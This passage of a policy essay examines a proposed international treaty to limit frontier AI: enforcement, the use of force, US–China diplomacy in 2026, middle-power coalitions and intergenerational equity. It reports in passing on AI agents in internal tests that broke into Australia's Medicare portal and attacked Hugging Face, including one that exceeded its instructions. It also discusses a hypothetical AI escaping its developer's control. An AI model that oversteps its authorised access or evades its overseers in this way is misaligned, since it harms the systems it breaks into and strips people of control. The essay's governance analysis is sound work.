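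A rule like the Antarctic Treaty's would remove that veto, but governments accepted the Antarctic rule for a place with few people, few commercial secrets and no agreed owner. Observers in Antarctica could also recognise a missile or a military base by sight. Inspectors making a surprise visit to a data centre could confirm that the chips matched the register, but they could not tell from the visit alone what the chips were computing.

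### Who decides that a state broke the treaty

Suppose that France and India were both parties to the MIRI agreement, and France suspected India of an illegal training run. France would notify India, as well as the technical body's director-general and the Executive Council. India would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If France found the explanation unsatisfactory, it could ask the council to examine the evidence. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, order India to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include military force.

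This is quick for a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and most international courts take years. But the procedure would work badly against the United States or China, because each could block a finding against itself. The draft does not provide for an appeal to a court.

If the council were deadlocked, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A mistaken claim about a secret data centre could be just as dangerous, and harder for outsiders to check.

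The drafters could bar an accused state from voting, or let a technical finding stand unless the whole council rejects it. The World Trade Organization adopted the second rule in 1995. A ruling on a trade dispute took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted against it. The system worked for more than two decades. But even when a voting rule prevents a powerful state from vetoing a decision, the state can still withdraw its support from the institution. The United States did this by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeal body could no longer hear cases.

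### Lessons from the International Criminal Court

The MIRI procedure judges states, although private companies train most frontier models. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Pearce argues that drafters should therefore study the International Criminal Court (ICC) as well as arms control bodies. The ICC is the leading example of an international institution that enforces obligations on parties other than states.

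Pearce thinks an AI treaty could borrow the International Criminal Court's (ICC) principle of complementarity. The ICC takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or genuinely unable to deal with it. Under an AI treaty, a national regulator would have the first chance to punish an illegal training run, and an international body would step in if the regulator did not. Drafters could also copy the ICC's rules on cooperation, which require member states to hand over evidence and freeze assets. This would help if a company, its data centre and its engineers were in three countries. Pearce also wants to stop companies from developing a model illegally where the rules are lax and then profiting from it elsewhere.

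The ICC tries only individuals, because the states that founded it rejected a French-led proposal to include companies. Pearce concedes this limit and doubts that governments would put AI development under an international criminal court. Some kind of penalty would be more realistic, and Pearce points to the EU AI Act, under which a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited use of AI. The turnover limit matters for frontier developers, for whom €35 million is a small sum. Regulators can impose a fine before anybody is hurt, whereas a liability claim is possible only after damage has occurred.

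The court's record also shows how much an international body depends on governments. It has no police force, and in 2024 Mongolia, a member, received Vladimir Putin on a state visit despite the court's warrant for his arrest. Complementarity would work best where a national regulator lacked money or expertise. A government protecting its leading AI company would be unlikely to hand over evidence. The threat of prosecution might still deter individual engineers, who may want to travel or work abroad later.

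### Sanctions and countermeasures

States can respond to a breach in several ways without using force. The simplest is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. For example, a country can refuse visas, or stop selling chips if no agreement obliges it to continue.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but is allowed as a response to another state's breach. In 1978, for example, an arbitral tribunal accepted that the United States could restrict French flights after France had interfered with an American airline's service to Paris. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to bring the offender back into compliance. The state using them should normally give notice and offer to negotiate first.

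Usually only an injured state is clearly entitled to take countermeasures. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility treat a breach of a disarmament treaty as an injury to every other party, because each party gives up its weapons on condition that the others do the same. A breach of a treaty limit on AI training would probably count as an injury to every other party for the same reason.

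Suspending an AI treaty in response to a serious breach would be self-defeating. Suspension is the usual remedy, and the law of treaties allows the other parties to use it. The United States did so in 2019, before leaving a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that it accused Russia of violating. But if China suspended an AI treaty because of an illegal American training run, both countries would have unrestricted programmes instead of just one.

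Economic sanctions avoid that problem but are slow. The UN Security Council imposed them on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, and the country kept its weapons. A large training run takes months, so it might finish before sanctions had much effect. The United States and China could also veto any Security Council sanctions against themselves.

### "Protective actions" and the ban on force

The MIRI draft provides for force as a last resort. Article XII lets any party take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to start. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing a data centre, even in a country that had not joined the treaty. The attacking state would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory or try to change the government. Other parties would promise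 not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action.

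Training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept anticipatory self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The classic test, which US secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote after British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, requires a threat that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some governments read the test more loosely and ask whether the state would lose its last chance to stop the attack by waiting. On that reading, a state could argue that stopping a training run was its last chance to prevent human extinction. But it would still have to show that an attack was coming, and nobody can show that a particular training run would produce a system that attacks anyone. The MIRI draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits is trying to build superintelligence, but this cannot bind a country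 outside the treaty.

Pre-emptive force against a more distant threat has much less support. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, would allow it against a latent threat of grave force, partly because they expect AI to improve the calculations behind self-defence. They call their conclusion "undeniably controversial". After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter.

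Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These precedents show that states use force to stop dangerous technology, but not that doing so is lawful. Calling an attack "protective action" would not make it lawful either. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* makes a similar objection to American military operations against Venezuela, which the US government presented as law enforcement.

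An attack under the draft is easier to justify when the target is a party to the treaty, because the target can be said to have consented. A government may allow foreign forces to act on its territory, as Iraq did when it asked for help against Islamic State in 2014. But lawyers dispute whether a state can consent years in advance to an attack that it opposes when it happens. The Charter also prevails over any conflicting treaty, and no treaty can legalise aggression. A party that was bombed could therefore argue that it had kept its right of self-defence, whatever Article XII said.

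An AI that escaped its developer's control would raise a different problem, because there might be no state behind it. In the October 2026 blog essay *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, Future of Citizenship asks how international law governs the use of force to stop such a system. No treaty specifically covers this, so lawyers would have to apply the general rules.

Suppose a rogue AI is running on servers in a country that refuses to switch them off. If it has only copied files abroad, other states have no right to bomb the servers. If it is shutting down foreign hospitals and power grids, with effects comparable to an air raid, the case for self-defence is much stronger. States sometimes justify acting against a group such as a terrorist organisation in another country by claiming that the country's government is "unwilling or unable" to stop it, and they could make the same claim about an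 AI. This doctrine is contested. Terranova (2023), who considers it in relation to AI and non-state actors, suggests dropping "unable" so that a country would not be open to attack merely because its government lacked the means to act.

Any force must also be necessary. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, frames necessity as whether the victim state has any reasonably available alternative. Cutting the servers' network connections might be such an alternative.

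International law supports force most clearly once an AI is already doing grave damage. Scher and colleagues want states to act during training, when the legal case is weakest, because they think a superintelligence would be impossible to stop later. The lawful way to act that early is through the Security Council, which can authorise force against a threat to peace without waiting for an armed attack. If the United States and China led the coalition, as Scher and colleagues intend, they would need seven more votes on the council and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. The draft treaty mentions an appeal to the council but lets states act without its approval.

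None of this would make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed state. If China bombed an American data centre, or the United States bombed a Chinese one, the attack could start a war as deadly as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

A less violent option is to build enforcement into the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or use chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running. A state that had agreed to this would find it hard to call a shutdown an attack. But whoever controlled the switches could abuse them, so Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use. Scher and colleagues expect ideal versions of secure chip controls to take another two to five years to develop.

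### AI agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes making some breaches harder to commit. States would build AI agents that generally obeyed their users but refused to do anything that violated a chosen treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids, for example, an agent would refuse a general's order to disable a grid.

The proposal's main advantage is that it might make monitoring less intrusive. A rival could concentrate on checking that a government was running the approved agents, instead of having to watch how it used them, including for military and intelligence work. The approved agents would also be less likely to exploit loopholes if their designers could make them follow a treaty's purpose as well as its wording.

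The paper rejects legal personhood for agents as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. It would instead attribute an agent's acts to the state that deployed it, under an updated reading of the existing rules on state responsibility. Agents could interpret a treaty by the ordinary rules of international law, which are based on the natural meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Alternatively, the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal to settle doubtful points.

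This method would work best with clear prohibitions. An agent can probably recognise an order to attack a power grid, but it would find the MIRI draft's ban on activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence much harder to apply. If engineers asked two agents to make a data centre's software 5% more efficient, an American agent might agree and a Chinese one refuse, even though both were following the treaty in good faith.

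The proposal would still require verification, because other countries would have to confirm which agents a government was running and that nobody had altered them. That requires the same technical methods that Baker and colleagues consider unfinished. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal belonged to a company, and nobody had ordered it to break the law. An agent that exceeds its instructions in this way might also fail to follow a treaty.

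Relying on AI systems to obey a treaty is circular when the treaty is about superintelligence. The MIRI agreement is based on the view that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably do what people intend. If developers could make such a system obey a treaty in every situation, they would have solved much of the problem that the treaty was meant to address. The idea is more promising for less capable agents and for narrower agreements, such as a promise not to attack hospitals.

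Even an AI agent that perfectly obeyed a treaty would need to know when its obligations had ended, because international law lets a state suspend a treaty after another party's serious breach. If the agent's own government could tell it that they had ended, the treaty would again depend on that government's word. If only an international body could do so, the state would give up a right that it keeps under almost every other treaty.

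## Which states must join, and whether they would

Inspectors and penalties can do little about a state that never joined the treaty. If every country except the United States and China joined, the treaty would cover only about a tenth of the computing power that the UN scientific panel counted, since the United States has 75% of it and China 15%. Such a treaty might make matters worse if developers moved to wherever the rules were loosest.

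A treaty written by the United States and China alone would cover about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power, but about 190 other states would have to live with a level of risk they had no part in choosing. The two powers would also need those states' help, because smaller clusters of chips become dangerous as algorithms improve. Other governments would have to register these clusters and admit inspectors, and they might not do so if they had no say in the rules.

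### Why a state would join

A country that stayed out of the treaty would bear few of its burdens but would still benefit, because preventing a catastrophe protects every country. Drafters can make staying out less attractive by choosing the conditions under which the treaty takes effect and by reserving some benefits for members.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications to enter into force, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This meant that no country had to cut its emissions until many others had promised to do the same. But after the United States pulled out in 2001, the rule gave Russia a strong bargaining position, because the protocol could not enter into force without it. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

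A similar clause for AI could count computing power. On the UN panel's figures, the United States alone would meet a 50% threshold, and no group of other states could. Any threshold above 85% would require both the United States and China, so either could prevent the treaty from taking effect. A clause that counted only ratifications would let the treaty take effect without either country. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example, took effect in 2021 after 50 ratifications, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

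A high ratification threshold reassures a government that would accept limits if its rival did, because it won't have to stop while its rival carries on. The exception is if the rival cheats, which inspectors would have to detect. But another government might prefer an open race to limits on both sides, because it expects to win or thinks the danger is imaginary. No threshold will persuade that government to ratify, so it would have to be offered something in return or change its view of the danger.

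A treaty could offer members access to advanced AI in exchange for accepting safety rules. In June 2026 the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Access through a treaty would attract countries without frontier developers, but the United States already has it. China would probably value advanced chips more, and the United States has been making it harder for China to get them.

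### What governments agreed to in 2026

None of the year's main international texts puts a binding limit on frontier AI.

| Text or proposal | Who supports it | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles | All G20 members | Nothing binding; governments should avoid creating new AI regulators |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September) | 22 leaders at first, more than 30 by late October | Nothing binding; asks companies to accept testing and UN members to explore a new institution |
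| US–China summit outcome (24 September) | Presidents Trump and Xi | A political promise to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents |
| Understanding on military AI (19 November) | Trump and Xi, by the American account | A political promise to keep humans involved in military decisions |
| Manchester Compact (proposed 30 November) | The British government | Nothing yet, since governments have not agreed a text |

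The G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles at a ministerial meeting in North Carolina a few weeks before the September summit, and the United States wanted leaders to adopt them formally in December, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Leaders or ministers from Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, all G20 members, also signed the September call to explore an international institution. The two positions are compatible if the principles concern only national regulators. Still, governments evidently find it easy to sign non-binding texts that favour different approaches.

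China also endorsed the Carolina Principles. In 2025 it had joined 60 other countries in signing a Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, as Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement* reported. Neither endorsement is much evidence that China would accept a binding limit.

### An agreement between the United States and China

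Starting with the strongest states has Cold War precedents. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow, in less than two weeks, to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The ban came into force that October, and more than 100 other states have since joined. France and China refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere.

The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They submitted identical texts in 1967, and other countries then won changes, including a promise of disarmament talks. India considers the treaty discriminatory and has never joined. An AI treaty that began this way could move quickly but might cause similar resentment.

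President Trump has repeatedly rejected international governance of AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about global warming. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him as refusing to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he took the same position before Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November.

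These speeches suggest that the US government would rather race than see both sides restrained, so even a well-designed entry-into-force clause would not persuade it to join. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the speeches do not bind his successor. Trump has also left room for a bilateral agreement. His objection is to "globalist" regulation, and two days after the UN speech he reached an agreement on AI with Xi.

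That agreement is modest. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The fact sheet used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general, so the two governments may not have agreed to discuss superintelligence as treaty drafters define it. Lee (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would trigger a notification or what information the governments would exchange.

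The November summit added little. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Public knowledge of the understanding on military AI comes largely from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's CNBC interview, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese summary in the same article mentions only keeping AI under human control.

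A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The United States was therefore withdrawing the benefit that could most easily have persuaded China to agree to a limit. It had security reasons for doing so, and a government that sees chips mainly as a military advantage will not readily trade them for a promise it cannot yet verify.

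### A treaty open to every state

A universal treaty would normally come out of the UN, where governments disagree about whether to have international rules on AI at all. Xinhua's Chinese service reported the main positions at a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and said any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus.

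The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council to share best practices and not to establish "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador favoured closer cross-border cooperation. The meeting produced no agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

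Under the consensus rule that Russia wants, any one of the UN's 193 members could block a treaty. Negotiators could instead adopt one by vote, as 122 states did in 2017 with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but every nuclear-armed state boycotted that UN conference. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons unacceptable, but it has not eliminated any. An AI treaty adopted by vote could have the same result, and countries worried about a catastrophe within a few years cannot wait for attitudes to change slowly.

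The UN is worth persisting with because most countries have few other ways to be heard. In Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah argues that African and other developing countries mostly use frontier models without producing them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the risks. Many also lack the regulators, computing resources and emergency teams to cope with an incident. He wants them to demand a formal voice for countries that host no frontier laboratories, mandatory incident reports and money for regulators. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, similarly told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest of the world, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

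The complaint is hard to dismiss. Australia is far richer than most of the countries Ohemeng-Boamah has in mind, yet it could do nothing about the OpenAI test that led to the Medicare breach, because nobody had told it about the test. The MIRI agreement would give such a country inspectors and limits, but no vote on changing the limits. A state might reasonably accept that to avoid extinction. It would have more reason to object if the two powers later decided that a risky system was safe enough to build, since its people would share the danger but not necessarily the profits.

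If each state had one vote, a majority could impose limits that fell mainly on the United States and China, and those two would leave. A double majority, as in the Montreal Protocol, might work better if one majority were counted by states and the other by computing power. Countries without frontier AI could not then force stricter rules on the United States or China, but they could stop the two from relaxing existing rules.

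### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers could also act first and hope that the leading states follow. The September call came mostly from such countries. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the text, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

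The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that the call does not create an agency or set the thresholds, and that governments would still have to negotiate any duty to test.

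Its organisers deliberately kept the demands mild and did not ask for a pause or a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb hopes that the United States and China will eventually join. He would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but has left the form open because some governments distrust the UN. Even so, several American allies were missing at the launch, including Britain, France, Italy and Poland.

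In commentary summarised by PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members admit to their markets only AI companies that test their models before release and accept independent audits. They also want these countries to agree on red lines for frontier development, with an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 in mind. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) likewise asks every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

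This plan does not need the consent of the United States or China. Each member could begin with its own law, and a treaty among them could take effect after a few ratifications. If the members' combined market were large enough, companies might apply the members' rules everywhere to avoid the expense of running two systems.

But market rules apply to products more easily than to experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal were in internal tests, and a company could keep its most capable model for its own research without selling it abroad. To cover this internal work, the coalition would have to refuse all of a company's products unless auditors could also see its internal training and testing. A company with a big enough home market might prefer to give up its foreign customers, and Chinese developers that sell little in the coalition's countries would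 lose even less by doing so.

The coalition would also have to expect American retaliation. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies, as Computer Weekly reported. The United States can also withhold its models, and it briefly used export controls to block foreign access to some of Anthropic's technology, according to Business Standard. A country facing AI-assisted cyberattacks might need an American model for defence more than the model's developer needs customers in that country.

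Having models of their own would make middle powers less vulnerable. In March 2026, Canadian and Norwegian ministers promised to explore working together on computing power and on frontier models designed around safety, according to the Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026). That is a long way from having such a model. Another frontier developer, even a careful one, would also add to the number that a treaty has to control.

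Britain's proposed Manchester Compact borrows from several of these routes. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on four "guardrails" during Britain's 2027 presidency, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Under these, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

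Few people know what form the compact would take. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico's reporting, quotes a source familiar with the government's discussions who spoke of something like a "coalition of the willing", but it also concludes that Burnham will need American and Chinese approval, which is a different plan. If every G20 member has to agree, the compact will probably be as undemanding as the Carolina Principles. Britain could instead go ahead without the United States, as the G20 did in Johannesburg in 2025. The US delegation stayed away from that summit and declined to join the leaders' declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The compact would then apply to US-based companies only when they did business in countries that had joined.

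### Whether international law is the wrong tool

Some critics think the difficulty of getting states to join suggests that treaties are the wrong instrument. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, published in a University of California, Davis law journal in May 2026, examines whether treaties suit a technology that may become as widespread as AI. It draws on theories of rational institutional design, which hold that states should fit an institution to the problem it has to solve. Countries agreeing on radio frequencies face a coordination problem, since none of them gains by causing interference once the frequencies are settled. Limiting an arms race is a cooperation problem and also requires monitoring and penalties, because each country may gain by cheating.

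The article therefore recommends separate agreements on specific problems. Its main example is armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons. Negotiators with a narrow subject have less to disagree about, and they can reuse methods that worked for earlier technologies.

This objection is persuasive against a single treaty on everything that AI touches, but less so against a treaty on catastrophic risk, which can also be narrow. A cap on training compute, for example, concerns a small number of developers and a type of chip that inspectors can count. But a narrow subject does not help much if the strongest states want to keep the weapon. Expert talks on autonomous weapons, the objection's chosen example, began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty.

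Dario Amodei also recommended "narrow" agreements to the Security Council, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Nearly every state could sign such a ban, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves. For the same reason, it would add little unless it obliged governments to control what private companies' models can do. It would not address loss of control over AI. Amodei's other suggestions, including common standards for testing models, would be more relevant to that problem.

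Part of the American government's objection is that, as Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." The government prefers to work with companies at home, through arrangements such as the accord that six of them signed in September, which Trump called "morally binding", as Nautilus reported. Ignorance is a poor reason to let developers build systems that they do not understand themselves, though it is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules that may soon be wrong.

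Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticised the September call and wants stricter action, but not through a treaty. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. In his view, the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and the laws against hacking. He expects the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

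Existing law can work sooner than a treaty, and governments can enforce it while they negotiate one. But Spielkamp's plan also depends on the United States wanting to restrain its own companies, and American or European prosecutors could do little about a Chinese laboratory whose staff and servers stayed in China.

### Whether incidents change what states want

Supporters of a treaty answer that a frightening event can change governments' interests. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than seven weeks later they signed the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In September 2026 António Guterres asked the United States and China for a dialogue like the one that Cold War rivals began once they recognised "shared existential risks".

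Some evidence suggests a similar change over AI. The leaders who signed the September call mentioned recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and breaking into real-world systems. Lee thinks such incidents make emergency contact the minimum that rival governments can agree on, and that the US–China channel could grow into a wider system of warnings and joint responses.

Britain's position has moved furthest. In 2025 it refused to sign the Paris statement, and by late 2026 it was trying to lead the negotiations. Prime Minister Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The change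 of prime minister explains part of the shift, and the attacks probably made it easier.

The same events did not change Trump's position, and the people closest to an incident do not always conclude that the world needs limits. Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. He asked for better monitoring and disclosure of incidents, but defended open-source models and warned against decisions based on fear. A treaty that restricted such models might have prevented his company from using the one it relied on to defend itself.

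The incidents so far have also done limited damage. A much worse one might frighten Washington and Beijing into accepting limits, but if either suspected the other of causing it, they might speed up development instead. A working hotline would make that suspicion less likely, and a finished draft treaty would let governments use the short period when they were willing to act. The test ban followed the Cuban crisis quickly, partly because diplomats had been negotiating since 1958. The United States and China have not announced any talks on limits for frontier AI, so after a similar scare they would have to start almost from nothing.

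## Intergenerational equity: what the principle says and its force in law

Nobody in treaty negotiations represents people who will be born in the next century, although they may suffer much of the harm from a bad decision. Intergenerational equity is the main principle in international law for taking them into account. It developed in environmental law, and nearly all the cases about it concern the environment.

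### Brown Weiss's planetary trust

International agreements mentioned future generations long before lawyers had a theory of what the living owe them. The 1946 whaling convention refers to safeguarding whale stocks for them, and the 1972 Stockholm Declaration recognised a responsibility to protect the environment for "present and future generations". Neither explained how to balance present needs against later ones. The American legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss tried to do so in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), the result of a UN-sponsored study. *Revisiting the Doctrine of Intergenerational Equity in Global Environmental Governance* (Collins, 2007) credits the book with turning a general concern into a detailed legal doctrine.

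Brown Weiss's model is the trust, an arrangement in which one person looks after property for somebody else's benefit. Each generation is a trustee of the Earth for those who come later. It is also a beneficiary, entitled to use what earlier generations left. She supports this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. A generation that did not know when in history it would live would want to receive the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation, with equally good access to its resources. Every generation should therefore pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it. Brown Weiss derives three principles from this, as she explains in United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*:

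- Conservation of options: keep natural and cultural resources diverse enough for later people to solve their own problems and pursue their own values.
- Conservation of quality: leave the environment, on balance, in no worse condition.
- Conservation of access: give everyone alive now fair access to these resources, and preserve that access for later generations.

A generation could preserve the quality of the environment without preserving options for later generations, for example by keeping its air and water clean while wiping out most species. Similarly, a trustee who sold shares in several companies and put all the money into one oil company might keep the fund's value but lose its diversity.

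The principles allow change. Brown Weiss rejects both strict preservation, which would keep poor countries poor, and the view that people can consume what they like because growth will make their descendants rich. A generation may use up some of a mineral if it passes on enough wealth and knowledge for its successors to find a substitute. But she concedes that such trade-offs still need a framework, and Collins notes that "overall" environmental quality may be too vague to mean anything. Without an agreed measure, a government could justify almost any project by pointing to benefits elsewhere.

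The book also lists more specific duties. States must conserve resources, ensure their fair use, avoid environmental harm, prevent disasters and compensate for damage. Preventing disasters includes setting safety standards for hazardous activities and monitoring them. States owe these duties to future citizens of other countries as well as their own. If one generation fails, the next must repair the damage, but it can spread the cost over several generations by borrowing.

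Brown Weiss sets no limit on how far ahead the duties reach. Standard cost-benefit analysis sets one in practice, because it discounts future costs. At 5% a year, damage worth $1 million in a hundred years counts as about $7,600 today. Collins cites a middle position from the political philosopher Avner de-Shalit, who thinks the duty to provide resources for future people weakens the further ahead they live, but the duty not to cause them enormous harm stays strong.

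### Sustainable development, precaution and rights

Suppose a government lets farmers pump water from an aquifer that takes thousands of years to refill. Under the better-known idea of sustainable development, the government should reconcile economic growth with protecting the environment. Intergenerational equity is one of several aims within that idea, along with poverty relief and public participation, so the government could give the farmers' income more weight than the needs of the people who will find the aquifer empty. Brown Weiss's principles would also allow the pumping, but the government would have to leave those people something comparable, such as desalination plants and the money to run them.

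The precautionary principle deals with scientific uncertainty. If hydrologists are sure that an aquifer will run dry in 80 years, the precautionary principle adds nothing, but intergenerational equity still applies. Precaution can also apply to an uncertain threat to people next week, which need not raise any question of fairness between generations.

A government can also accept duties towards later generations without accepting that they hold rights, as UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the subject did. Brown Weiss wants both, arguing that if the living have only duties, they will define those duties in their own favour. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (Brown Weiss, 2008) adds that they may then act from a sense of "noblesse oblige". If later generations have rights, people have to consider a decision from their point of view. She would let a guardian enforce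 these rights in court, much as a guardian acts for a small child.

### Whether it is a general principle of law

If intergenerational equity were a general principle of law, it would bind every state. Shortly before the International Court of Justice gave its 2025 climate opinion, Manbeck argued in *Intergenerational Equity as a General Principle of Law* that the principle has this status, citing its wide recognition in multilateral agreements, international decisions and domestic law.

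References to future generations are common in treaties. Under the UN climate convention, parties "should" protect the climate for present and future generations. The World Heritage Convention of 1972 recognises a duty to pass on natural and cultural sites. The Moon Agreement of 1979 requires "due regard" for the interests of present and future generations, although fewer than 20 states have joined it. But many of the other references are in preambles, which do not impose duties of their own. States that accept the same wording may also disagree about what it requires.

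The Court discussed intergenerational equity in paragraphs 155 to 157 of the climate opinion, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). It noted that states understood the principle differently but called its relevance to climate obligations "undisputable". It described present generations, in language close to Brown Weiss's, as "trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on.

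The Court then limited the principle's legal force in paragraph 157. It treated the principle as a form of equity *infra legem* (within the law), which judges use to choose the fairest of several possible readings of a rule, but which cannot displace a rule or go beyond it. Elsewhere the Court said that this and the other guiding principles are not "standalone obligations" within the climate treaties.

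This gives Manbeck part of what she wanted. The Court has long called equity a general principle that is directly applicable as law, and it has now included intergenerational equity in that principle. But it treated intergenerational equity only as a guide to interpretation, so a state that sued another for breaching intergenerational equity alone would probably lose.

### What "due regard" might require

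The most practical sentence in paragraph 157 says that states need to take "due regard for the interests of future generations" into account when they decide on and carry out policies to meet their obligations. The term "due regard" had already come up in disputes between states. In a 2015 case about Britain's marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, a tribunal said that the regard Britain owed Mauritius depended on how important Mauritius's rights were, how badly the reserve would impair them, and whether Britain had alternatives.

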